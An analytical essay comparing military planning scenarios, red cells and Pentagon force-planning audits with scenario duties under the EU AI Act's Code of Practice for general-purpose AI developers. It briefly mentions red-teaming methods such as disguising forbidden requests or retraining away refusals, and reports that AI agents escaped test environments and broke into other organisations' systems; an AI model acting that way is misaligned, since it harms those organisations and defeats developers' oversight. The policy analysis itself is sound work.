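# Defence planning scenarios and wargaming as templates for AI risk scenarios

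## Planning scenarios, wargames and the EU rules for AI developers

A planning scenario is a standard description of a possible future conflict. Defence ministries use these scenarios to test whether their current or planned forces would cope, not to predict wars. In its 1993 Bottom-Up Review, for instance, the US Department of Defense tested American forces against two nearly simultaneous wars, an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean attack on South Korea. It used them to work out how many divisions, ships and transport aircraft the country needed.

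In a wargame, players make decisions for the opposing sides in such a conflict. Umpires, written rules or both determine the result of each move, which gamers call adjudication. In the 1920s and 1930s, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a war with Japan, moving model ships across a floor while umpires worked out the damage. An analyst can calculate how many ships would sink under a given weight of fire, but it is harder to calculate whether the opposing admiral would come within range, so a wargame has a player make that decision.

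The red cell is the group that thinks and acts as the opponent. It may play one side of a wargame or go through a plan on paper. Suppose a staff intends to supply an island through its only deep harbour and has worked out how to protect the convoys. The red cell, a handful of officers who know the enemy's equipment and habits, might leave the convoys alone and mine the harbour mouth.

AI developers use the term "red-teaming" for something narrower than a red cell's work. Their testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, for example by disguising a forbidden request or retraining the model slightly to remove its refusals. A red cell tests a plan, including the planners' assumptions, and its members pursue their own aims and adapt when the plan changes. A tester who gets a model to explain a dangerous procedure has found a fault in the model. A red cell looking at the same case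 might object that the attacker would never have used this model, because he could download one without safeguards.

Armed forces use scenarios in both operational planning and force planning. Operational planning covers the use of existing forces, such as which brigade boards which ship and in what order. Force planning covers the forces a country will have in ten or twenty years, and so what it should buy now. A weak force-planning scenario can go unnoticed for much longer than a weak operational plan, which may fail in the field within months. Meanwhile, the scenario affects budgets, since a long war at sea makes a better case for ships than a short one on land. In the Pentagon, several offices and the military services share the work of producing these scenarios.

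AI developers' scenarios fall somewhere between the two. The model usually exists by the time the developer assesses it, as in operational planning, but the outcome can affect whether the company is allowed to sell a product it has already paid for.

### What a developer promises to do

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (the Code), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments by which these developers can meet those duties. The Code concerns "systemic risks", which the Act defines as risks that are specific to the most advanced models and whose effects can spread at scale and are large enough to matter to the EU market or to society.

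Under Measure 2.1 the developer identifies the risks. Four of them no signatory may leave out:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

Beyond these, the developer compiles its own list from five broad types of risk, ranging from public health to "society as a whole". It must consider past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

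Under Measure 2.2, which is one sentence long, signatories will then develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail" for each risk. The Glossary adds little, defining a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Neither passage sets a minimum number of scenarios, provides a template, or requires a scenario to name an attacker, a target or a sequence of events.

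Everything therefore depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Best practice means what developers of such models accept among themselves as best. So on one permissible reading, a company unsure whether three scenarios are enough may look at what its competitors do. A recital supports a stricter reading, since signatories recognise in it that appropriate measures will "often" mean at least the state of the art. But it is not obvious what the state of the art in writing AI risk scenarios would be, or who could certify it, though defence planners have been doing a similar task for decades.

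The later steps build on the developer's scenario. For the risk of cyber-attacks, the scenario might be that a criminal group of five uses the model to break into the control systems of a regional electricity company. Under Measure 3.3, the developer carries out risk modelling, which means specifying the pathways to the harm. In one pathway, the group could gain access to the model, get round its refusals, find a flaw in the company's software, turn the flaw into a working attack, and do its damage before the engineers can cut it off. Under Measure 3.4, the developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros.

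Signatories promise to use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" for both the modelling and the estimate, but the wording for the underlying scenarios is looser. However good the methods are, a pathway that nobody wrote down counts as zero in the estimate, unless the developer adds an allowance for what it may have overlooked. Measure 3.2 partly addresses this by including open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and the modelling has to take account of the results.

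Under Measure 4.1, the developer decides whether each identified risk is acceptable. It first defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of what the model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. For risks outside the four compulsory ones, it may use other criteria if tiers do not fit. The decision must include a safety margin for such things as weak testing, safeguards that users may circumvent, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. The developer both defines and justifies the tiers, so it writes the scenario and also sets the standard for acceptable risk.

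### What the scenario decides, and who sees it

A scenario also affects how hard the developer has to test. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must at least match the skill of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" in drawing out what the model can do. Matching a bored student takes an afternoon of clever prompting, but to match a funded team with its own engineers, the testers may have to retrain the model and connect it to specialised tools. A developer that writes weaker misuse actors into its scenarios therefore lowers this requirement, although its techniques must still be state-of-the-art and minimise the risk of underestimating the model.

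The Code does describe one opponent precisely. Samwald and colleagues define "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on one operation, with major attack infrastructure of their own but no prior access to the target. A defence planner would recognise this as the enemy's order of battle. But it applies only to the Security Goal in Measure 6.1, where a developer states which attackers its protections against model theft and unauthorised access are meant to stop. The Code has no equivalent description of the people who might misuse a model after release. Appendix 1 lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk, but the developer fills in the values.

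Scenarios also affect whether a new model needs outside evaluation for a given risk. It does not need one if the developer can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older model. Among other conditions, the developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for that risk, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences, and no known difference between the models may indicate a material increase in risk. A developer with few and vague scenarios can meet the first condition more easily than one with many detailed ones, because material differences are harder to identify when there is little detail to compare. The benchmark condition reduces this problem only as far as the benchmarks cover the risk.

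Where no exemption applies, Appendix 3.5 requires developers to use independent external evaluators, meaning people or firms with no financial or managerial dependence on the developer. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The evaluators test the model, but nothing in the appendix makes them responsible for reviewing the scenarios or writing rival ones. The information they receive (the model's specification, training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate) does not expressly include the scenarios. Measure 3.2 lists red-teaming as one example of a test method, and Appendix 4.5 includes it as a check on network and physical security. Both uses come after the developer has decided which risks to worry about, whereas a military red cell would have contributed most while the developer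 was making that decision.

Finally, the developer writes its Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.3 lists what the report must document. The list omits the scenarios but includes the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates, the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model, and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

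The AI Office can arguably still expect to find the scenarios in the report. The report must describe the results of risk identification "and any information relevant to understanding them", and scenario writing is part of risk identification. Under the Glossary's rule, a list after the word "including" is a minimum. A developer could reply that the only listed item about the identification process refers to Measure 2.1 but not to Measure 2.2. I think both readings are possible.

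In practice a company can hardly describe the results of its modelling without sketching the scenarios behind them, but a regulator cannot learn from that sketch which scenarios the company considered and dropped. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of their key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

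### Who has signed, and what binds them

The Code is voluntary. Independent experts prepared the text and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also lists the signatories. In September 2026 the list had 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

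Article 55 of the AI Act binds every developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duty to write scenarios comes from the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have met their obligations.

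These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical conversations with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

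In August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had announced the first use of the new powers, to request information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions, and confirmed that the recipients included Chinese firms.

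In November the Commission again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped their test environments that summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission now wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg they expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although the Act has exemptions for research. A Commission spokesperson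 confirmed only the requests for information.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the first safety questions were about outside testing and monitoring after release. She did not mention scenarios. Yet whether a developer had foreseen an agent breaking out of its own test environment depends first on the scenarios it had considered, and only then on monitoring.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell among its supporters. The groups argue that because the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, for example on evaluation results. Such verification would catch a developer that misreported a test, but not one that honestly reported the results of a test it had made too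 easy, perhaps without meaning to. Armed forces have also long written the tests they are judged by, and the results can be seen in audits, wargames and wars.

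## How defence ministries build a standard planning scenario

In the 1990s the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each used their own scenarios, assumptions and methods of analysis to work out what forces they needed. Each method tended to favour the forces that the service already preferred. If the Navy asked for more ships and the Air Force for more fighters, the Secretary of Defense had no common basis for choosing between them, and meetings about priorities stalled over whose assumptions were right. *Defense Strategy* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, attributes this account to defence officials.

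In 2002, under Donald Rumsfeld, the Pentagon set up a shared process, later called Support for Strategic Analysis. Michael Fitzsimmons, who took part in it as a staff member and as a consultant, describes two further motives in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a U.S. Army War College monograph. Planners had been deriving their requirements mostly from one pair of wars, against Iraq and North Korea, so the founders wanted a wider range of scenarios, with alternative assumptions inside each. They also wanted senior leaders, who knew little about the scenarios behind the results, to choose and approve those scenarios.

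The rules of the process are public, in the Department of Defense's six-page directive *Support for Strategic Analysis (SSA)* (2011), but the scenarios are mostly secret. The directive is good evidence of which office had to write what and who made the final decision, but not of whether the offices followed it or whether anyone ever changed a budget because of a scenario.

### Three documents from three offices

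For each threat, the Pentagon planned to produce three documents, each more detailed than the last. To see how they fit together, suppose planners worry about an attack on a small allied country that American troops can reach only by sea.

The civilian office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy writes the Defense Planning Scenario. It covers the threat, the opponent's capabilities, American objectives, the broad strategic approach, and the assumptions everyone must use from then on. In the invented case, the neighbour attacks, the United States aims to hold the capital, the ally opens its port, and American forces get 14 days' warning.

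The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior military officer, then writes the concept of operations and a list of the main forces, such as ships and fighter squadrons. Here its officers decide that holding the capital takes ten battalions, which must be in place six days after the attack.

Finally, analysts in the Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE) produce the Detailed View. It contains a refined estimate of the numbers and types of units, in enough detail for the services' computer models of a whole campaign. For the invented war, it would add engineers, fuel and medical units, and a shipping schedule on which one battalion arrives every two days. Once CAPE approves the data, the rest of the department can use it to prepare budgets. Officials told GAO that a Detailed View for a single threat took one to two years to build and approve.

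*Open Scenario Study, Phase I* (Dechant, Thomason and colleagues, 2008) explains that the Joint Staff once divided the planning scenario into two tiers. Tier 1 contained the road to war, the opponent and its partners, American objectives, the assumptions and some variations. Tier 2 added the broad US course of action. A team that wanted to devise its own response, for instance in a wargame, could use Tier 1 alone. A scenario that includes the response is less useful for this, because the players start from what somebody has already decided to do.

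The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies intelligence estimates on the opponent for all three documents, including how foreign armies and armed groups would be expected to fight, and it "validates" them. In the directive, the Department of Defense uses that word narrowly to mean confirming that the assumptions are plausible, without judging whether the events are likely. In the invented case, the agency could therefore validate either 14 days' or four days' warning.

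Three other offices draft the documents, but the armed services are involved throughout. They supply data, pay for many of the tools, and check that the documents represent their capabilities correctly, so they help define the problem on which they will later test their own forces. Disputes that the staffs cannot settle go to the Secretary of Defense.

The directive also restricts how analysts may use existing war plans. The department keeps "current baselines", which are sets of data drawn from regional commanders' plans. Analysts may use these as a starting point for studies, but not to evaluate the plans themselves. Commanders may have agreed to share their data only on this condition. As a result, analysts studying future forces could start from a current plan without being allowed to assess whether it was sound.

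### What the services do with the scenarios

The forces named in these documents give the services a common starting point, not a list of what to buy. Each service then applies its own method. GAO described these methods as they stood in September 2018.

The Army used approved planning scenarios to work out the size of the force and the mix of units it needed. Its senior leaders then decided what to cut and what to expand within the available budget. The Army did this every year, looking about five years ahead.

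The Navy began with the ships it needed in peacetime. It then tested each part of the fleet against the scenario that strained that part most, compared the wartime and peacetime needs, and based its long-term goals on the more demanding of the two. The choice of scenario might therefore make no difference for a type of ship that peacetime patrols already keep busy. The Navy looked as far ahead as 2030 because ships take a long time to build.

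Air Force staff responsible for 12 functions, from air superiority to moving cargo, did much of the analysis themselves as part of the yearly budget. The Marine Corps ran large reviews when its commandant ordered them. In the most recent one, Marine Corps Force 2025, planners used a single planning scenario to compare how alternative forces would fare against an opponent of nearly equal strength.

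The services shared a starting point, but the Secretary could not compare their results because they looked at different years and counted different things. Only a further analysis of all the forces together could have shown whether another submarine was worth more than another squadron.

Most users seem to have been content, at least early on. When Dechant and colleagues surveyed organisations across American defence, over 60 per cent of respondents said the existing or planned classified scenarios met their needs. Some wanted more long-term scenarios and a broader range of challenges. But the figure only measures satisfaction, and a service might be satisfied with a scenario because it supports what the service already wants to buy.

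CAPE withdrew from the process in 2012 and the Joint Staff withdrew in 2015, but the services kept using the older documents. Since 2019 the services and US Special Operations Command have developed their own replacement, the Joint Force Operating Scenario, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. Much of the work is therefore done by the organisations whose forces the scenario is supposed to test.

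### How NATO divides the work

NATO has the harder task of planning for members that each keep their own armed forces and budgets. Much as the Pentagon does, it uses scenarios as "test beds" for future forces, a phrase Dechant and colleagues quote from a 2003 NATO Defense College paper.

NATO plans in cycles of about four years. Member governments first agree on political guidance, including how many operations the alliance should be able to run at once and at what scale. Its two military headquarters, called strategic commands, then work out what capabilities those operations would require, regardless of which country supplies them. NATO staff divide the total into targets for each member, and the members examine one another's targets together. Each country joins the discussion of its own targets but cannot block them if all the others agree, a rule NATO calls "consensus minus one". The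 staff later review each country's progress.

A NATO member has a say in the alliance's planning guidance, as an American service has a say in the Pentagon's scenario. But the Navy calculates for itself how many ships the scenario requires, while a common NATO headquarters calculates what forces Denmark should provide. The other allies can hold Denmark accountable for meeting that requirement, but they cannot make it pay. The Pentagon has a weaker check on the analysis, but the Secretary of Defense can order the Navy to act on the results.

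### One scenario among many

In the invented case, the planners assumed 14 days' warning. If ships start sailing as soon as the warning comes, the troops have 14 days to arrive before the attack and six after it, or 20 in all. At one battalion every two days, ten battalions arrive and the plan passes. With four days' warning, they have only ten days, so five battalions arrive and the plan fails.

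With *W* days of warning, the number of battalions in place on the sixth day of the war is (*W* + 6) / 2, rounded down. The plan needs ten, so *W* must be at least 14. The standard scenario gives exactly 14 days, so the plan would fail with one day less. A summary that reports only a "pass" would not show this.

Paul Davis of RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government, describes a way to deal with this problem in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012). He calls it capabilities-based planning, and the Pentagon adopted the term in 2001. It aims to find forces that the country can afford and that would cope with a wide range of possible challenges.

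The analyst first lists what is uncertain. Davis's list includes each side's aims and strategy, circumstances such as warning time, the size of the forces, how well they fight, and physical facts such as the weather. It also includes the model used to calculate the result. For instance, the formula above assumes that every battalion is equally useful and that the port never jams.

Each uncertain item then becomes one dimension of a space, and a scenario is a point in that space, with a specific value for every item. "War with North Korea" therefore covers a whole region of the space, with many possible wars in it. The analyst calculates results across the region to find where a force starts to fail.

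Suppose the planners of the invented war have two proposals. One is to buy faster ships, which would land a battalion every day. The other is to permanently station five battalions in the allied country and leave the shipping as it is. The table gives the minimum warning, in days, that each proposal would need against a weaker, a standard and a stronger opponent.

| | 8 battalions needed | 10 battalions needed | 15 battalions needed |
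|---|---|---|---|
| Present plan | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Faster ships | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Five battalions already there | 0 | 4 | 14 |

The present plan and both proposals pass the standard scenario, which requires ten battalions and gives 14 days' warning. A planner who tested only this scenario would keep the present plan because it costs nothing extra. Across a wider range of scenarios, both proposals are clearly better than the present plan, but in different wars. Stationing troops abroad works against a surprise attack by a weaker opponent, while faster ships help more against a strong opponent who takes longer to prepare.

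Davis also wants analysts to change several assumptions at once. Ordinary sensitivity analysis changes them one at a time, which can miss the combination that matters. With the faster ships and 14 days' warning, 20 battalions arrive. If the warning is only four days, ten arrive, which is still enough. Ten also arrive if the warning is 14 days but the port is damaged, so that a battalion can land only every two days. If the warning is short and the port is damaged, only five arrive. This combination is plausible because an opponent planning a surprise attack has good reason to hit the port on the same day.

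The invented battalion case has a real counterpart in a chart that Davis and his colleagues showed senior officials in the later 1990s. It plotted warning time against the strength of the threat, with the standard case as a single dot. They judged that American forces could not have dealt effectively with wars that began at short notice. They thought that even fairly small forces with precision weapons would have let the United States cope with many more cases if they could arrive quickly, though some of these cases also depended on luck, such as having capable and responsive allies. The warning scale ran below zero to cover governments that start to deploy only after the war has begun, as in the invented case, where a government that waits until four days after the attack has one battalion in place on day six. Davis presents the chart as a schematic illustration, so it does not show how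 large the gap was.

The obvious difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten uncertain inputs with three possible values each give 59,049 scenarios, and a real campaign model has far more inputs. Davis suggests exploring widely with a simple model of perhaps three to 12 variables, then picking a small set of test cases that covers the different kinds of problem. In a study of long-range conventional strikes, he and his colleagues settled on three kinds of case: one that demanded a very fast response, one that required intelligence good enough to find moving targets, and one that involved facilities buried deep underground. A force that passes all three will probably manage in whatever situation comes up, and the rest of the organisation can go on using the same small set.

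The results then depend on how the analysts choose the set of cases. Davis warns them not to narrow the range by following conventional wisdom or avoiding controversy, and notes that clients' representatives sometimes resist going beyond the standard cases. The method also doesn't settle the final choice, because someone still has to decide how much a surprise attack matters compared with a stronger opponent. Davis shows that the same expensive option can look worthwhile under one set of strategic beliefs and wasteful under another.

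He is describing his and his institute's own work, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he is frank about its early problems in government. Some officials took capabilities-based planning to mean that they should not discuss particular adversaries, and they often failed to make the choices needed to stay within budget. The invented case shows why the first was a mistake, since nobody can say how long the voyage takes or whether there is a port without a particular country in mind.

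Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019), in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, a RAND study for the Army, conclude that any workable method has to consider threats and capabilities together, and also plan a second time starting from the existing budget and forces. If the affordable force falls short of what the scenarios require, the shortfall represents the risk that the government is knowingly accepting. I would add that this holds only for the risk that the scenarios reveal, and in the standard case above the shortfall is zero.

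The Pentagon's first planning scenarios contained something like Davis's variables. According to Fitzsimmons, they gave alternative settings for each key variable. In 2005 the policy office dropped this feature while shortening the documents, on the grounds that the analysts using the scenarios had not used it. Some participants saw the change as an admission of defeat, because handling uncertainty had been one of the main reasons for starting the process.

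### Six tensions in the Pentagon's process

Fitzsimmons uses six tensions to explain, in general terms, why an organisation would give up the part of a method that dealt with its central problem. He thinks a centrally managed process with plenty of staff could satisfy both sides of each tension, but in practice different parts of the Pentagon wanted different things.

Planners have to trade off studying a few scenarios in depth against studying many in outline. An uncertain future calls for many, but the outcome of a battle depends on so many details that analysts always want to know more about the case in front of them, and the Pentagon habitually favours detail. *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, a 2016 review by Davis that Congress had ordered, recommended moving away from detail, towards simpler models and wargames with human players. Scenarios are also expensive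 to develop. The organisations that Dechant and colleagues surveyed put their combined spending at over $80 million a year.

A second conflict arises because detail also takes time, and senior leaders change their priorities faster than staffs can finish the data. A third is between scenarios and existing war plans. Both should influence what the country buys, but separate staffs produce them, and a commander with a real plan for next year may have little patience for a hypothetical war 15 years away.

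Civilians and officers also disagreed about who should write what. At first the civilian policy office included a concept of operations in its scenarios, which caused constant friction with the military staffs. After 2005 it wrote only the objectives, assumptions and broad approach, and the Joint Staff took on more of the rest. The division between the first two documents is partly a result of this dispute.

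The remaining two tensions matter most for anyone who wants to copy the method.

#### Likely or merely plausible

In its directive, the Department of Defense defines a scenario as a plausible challenge, which need not be the most likely one. The department thus avoids deciding how likely a war must be before a country should plan for it. That is reasonable because a scenario is meant as a test rather than a prediction.

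But the question comes back when people have to agree on the details. Fitzsimmons describes arguments over whether the United States would really send combat troops to a given continent and whether an ally would offer a given share of the parking space at a commercial airport. He considers the answers entirely subjective and impossible to verify. An office can therefore delay a scenario for as long as it keeps disputing an assumption.

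An assumption that an ally will let its airport be used in a war is part fact and part political guess. Staff can check the facts by measuring the airport, looking up what the ally has agreed to, and seeing what it did in the last crisis. They can't check whether the ally's government would keep its word with missiles landing on its cities, so they can only vary that guess.

Plausibility is also a weak test, because far more wars are plausible than any ministry can study. Someone has to choose among them, and in the American system the policy office sets the priorities. Whoever sets them must have some idea of which wars are more likely or would do more damage, even if the document doesn't include such an estimate. If the reasons aren't written down, an outsider cannot tell whether the office left out a scenario because it seemed unlikely or because it was awkward.

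The services had reason to fight over assumptions, even though the managers kept telling them that these were only starting points. Fitzsimmons found that too few people varied the assumptions afterwards, so the starting point often became the final answer. In the invented case, a service that wants faster ships would be foolish to accept an assumption of 14 days' warning on the promise that somebody will later test a warning of four days.

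#### Consensus or new ideas

The Pentagon wanted both an open, collaborative process involving all the affected organisations and fresh thinking about how to fight. Fitzsimmons shows how these aims conflict. If the Army and the Marines both claim a mission, the scenario writers give some of it to each. If a drone swarm might be the best way to destroy a target but current doctrine does not cover swarms, they choose another weapon. Each compromise is reasonable, but together they produce a scenario in which American forces fight much as they already do and every organisation has a role. A force tested on that scenario will tend to look about right.

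Mazarr and colleagues similarly thought the process was basically sound, but criticised its tendency to settle on a single approved version of a scenario, which excluded other forms the same war might take and other ways of fighting it.

Ending the cooperation would not solve the problem, because no single office knows enough about submarines, airlift, satellites and foreign armies to write a credible scenario alone. Fitzsimmons adds that a service is more likely to accept a scenario's consequences for its budget if it helped write the scenario. Even a brilliant scenario from a small independent team might be ignored. Mazarr and colleagues nevertheless suggest keeping such a team to constantly produce rough scenarios and alternative concepts of operations, and to offer the best for full development. This would give new ideas a way in, although the established offices would presumably still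 decide which ones to take up.

In its comments on the audit, the Pentagon said its rules had never required consensus, and it asked GAO to write that the offices had "coordinated" the documents. GAO replied that officials had described a desire for consensus, and that this desire had helped to make the documents slow and inflexible. Both accounts can be right, because a service that lost an argument could take it to the Secretary of Defense, but a Secretary has no time to rule on details such as airport parking, and the staffs found it easier to give each service something.

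## What audits and insiders found about scenarios and favoured programmes

The Pentagon set up its common system in 2002 partly because each service had been choosing assumptions that suited its own forces. GAO reported in 2019 that the problem had persisted under that system. Officials told the auditors that the services had got their favoured programmes (the weapons, units and projects they already wanted to keep or buy) written into the shared starting point, and had then avoided analyses that might count against those programmes.

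The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the audit, which ran from August 2017 to February 2019. The auditors compared the department's rules with the scenario documents its offices had produced since 2012. They also looked at examples of the services' recent analyses and interviewed officials from the four services and the three central offices that ran the process: the policy office, the Joint Staff and CAPE. The public report leaves out secret material, including which service had made which doubtful assumption.

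### How a favoured programme gets into a scenario

The auditors found that in September 2018 the library held no Detailed View, the fullest of the three scenario documents, for any threat. The Joint Staff had retired all its concepts of operations that March because they were outdated or did not fit the new defence strategy, although the services could still consult them. In August the policy office sent out short updates of three planning scenarios, but by then all four services had finished the analysis for their next budget requests. The services had meanwhile revised the old concepts of operations on their own, for example to update the enemy's capabilities, so their results no longer rested on the same assumptions.

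GAO had to rely on interviews for evidence about favoured programmes. Officials from the three central offices said that the services had used their part in drafting the documents to get their preferred major forces included. According to Joint Staff officials, nothing in the process prevented this. A service could use any force already in its spending plans, because the aim was to overwhelm the opponent. Fitzsimmons writes in his U.S. Army War College monograph that the managers of the process also sometimes suspected service planners of padding the force lists.

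Suppose the Air Force plans to buy a new fighter and gets three squadrons of it into the starting point for the invented war over the small ally. Its analysts run the campaign and the capital holds, so the Air Force can report that an approved scenario uses all three squadrons. But the run shows only that three squadrons are enough. To show that the country needs them, the analysts would have to run the campaign again with two squadrons, or with none and more missiles, and find that the capital falls.

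The services seldom made such comparisons. Officials from both the services and the central offices told GAO that the services were reluctant to carry out or share analyses of very different forces, for fear of endangering the forces they had or limiting their options. If a service had run the campaign without its new fighter and found that the capital still held, its rivals could have used the result to argue against the fighter.

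The four services also left important assumptions about the war untested. They tended to assume that their units would be highly ready when it began, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more. This assumption matched the level set in official guidance, but it could decide the result. For example, the invented plan needs ten battalions and lands exactly ten, so it fails if one of them is unfit to fight.

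The Air Force did try some alternatives for its 2019 budget request. It estimated how risk would change with different rates of buying the F-35 fighter and different spending on munitions and base defence. It found that it could lower the risk by keeping F-35 purchases steady instead of increasing them and spending the savings on munitions. A service intent on protecting its fighters would have been unlikely to publicise that result. GAO cites the study as an example of analyses that services carried out on instruction, which suggests that they could do this work when their leaders insisted.

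However, the Air Force asked only how fast to buy the F-35, not whether it needed the aircraft. It varied its own spending but not factors outside its control, such as warning time or enemy strength. GAO gives no figures for the change in risk and does not say whether the Air Force acted on the result.

Nobody routinely made such comparisons across the services. At the time of the audit, the Navy was planning to enlarge its fleet by as much as 25 per cent, and the Air Force wanted 24 per cent more squadrons. The department did compare proposals in its yearly budget review, but officials said the review was too short and too narrow to determine which increase would do more to win a particular war.

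### The cost-assessment office withdraws

CAPE had lost confidence in the process years before the audit. Fitzsimmons reports that Christine Fox, then CAPE's director, decided in 2011 to stop producing the most detailed data sets, and that the office disbanded the team that analysed whole campaigns. GAO's officials say production of the data sets ended in 2012.

Fox wanted the staff for other work and also had doubts about the method. The process had come to depend on computer models with so many inputs that even the modellers could not fully understand the results. Many officials believed that the services used such models to justify programmes they had already chosen. The complexity would have helped the services do this, because it made it hard for outsiders to find the one assumption that produced the answer.

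CAPE's withdrawal gave the services more control over the analysis, and much of the work on strategy and forces moved back to their staffs. In 2014 one of the Navy's most senior analysts complained that the Pentagon too often based big decisions on separate studies that did not cover the services together, "if analysis is used at all". The Joint Staff disbanded its own scenario team in 2017.

### The 2012 strategy review

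Senior leaders had a good opportunity to use the scenarios in 2011. In April President Obama told the Pentagon to find $400 billion in savings over ten years, and in August Congress set a slightly higher figure. The department had to decide which missions it could still afford and which forces it needed for them. It had recently finished a set of scenarios for such decisions, with three alternative futures that each combined several operations over a decade.

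The Joint Staff and CAPE each began a study of the choices. Both offices helped run the scenario process, but their leaders chose to work from existing war plans and data on current operations instead of its scenarios. During the review, the new Secretary of Defense, Leon Panetta, issued planning guidance that omitted all of the draft's references to the scenario process. His predecessor, Robert Gates, had left his deputy to sign all three documents that set out the new scenarios.

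That autumn a second working group, led jointly by the Joint Staff and the policy office, made only limited use of the scenarios. Regional commanders were especially sceptical of them. Some leaders wanted to discuss other hypothetical wars, and a couple of dozen senior people could not easily work through several sets of overlapping operations in a series of meetings. The group finished with a tabletop wargame, for which the staff pieced together scenarios from various sources. By then it was November, and the department had to close its budget.

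Fitzsimmons, who watched these events from inside, concludes that the scenarios had little influence on the budget or on the strategy published in January 2012. Leaders who knew the scenarios tended to see them as bureaucratic compromises, inventions of the policy staff or poor versions of real war plans. Gunzinger (2013), in *Shaping America's Future Military*, suspects that the review had less effect on the budget than the Pentagon claimed. The services had submitted their proposed cuts before the review's guidance was ready to inform them fully. Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, had run the Pentagon's central staff for an earlier review.

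According to Davis's report to Congress, the leaders knew how uncertain their plans were, despite their lack of interest, but "have not been well served by analysis that suppresses uncertainty" (quoted in Fitzsimmons, 2018, *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy*).

A service could have good reason to fight over a scenario even if the Secretary ignores it. Tailoring the scenario would gain the service little at the Secretary's level, but Fitzsimmons thinks the scenarios were more useful lower down, where staffs set the requirements for particular weapons and draw up detailed programmes. Those staffs need a lot of data, and a programme that rests on officially accepted assumptions has an advantage in competing for money.

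### Many reviews, much the same force

The Pentagon reviewed its strategy and forces in 1993, 1997, 2001, 2006 and 2010, and each time added new missions or new combinations of wars. Gunzinger compares the forces set out in the 1993 and 2010 reviews.

| | 1993 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Active Army divisions | 10 | 10 |
| Marine expeditionary forces | 3 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 12, one in reserve | 11 |
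| Attack submarines | 45–55 | 53–55 |
| Bombers | up to 184 | 162 |
| Ships in total | 346 | 288 |

The force had shrunk somewhat and its weapons had improved, but its composition had changed little. Gunzinger partly blames the planning scenarios, which he calls a "chokepoint" for change. Planners had assumed that in the two wars in the 1993 review, American forces could use bases close to the enemy, control the air, sail safely near the coast and rely on their communications. A short-range fighter looks like a good purchase for such a war, but a much worse one if enemy missiles close the nearby airfields on the first day, as Chinese or Iranian missiles might. The Pentagon still went on using a small number of scenarios of the older kind.

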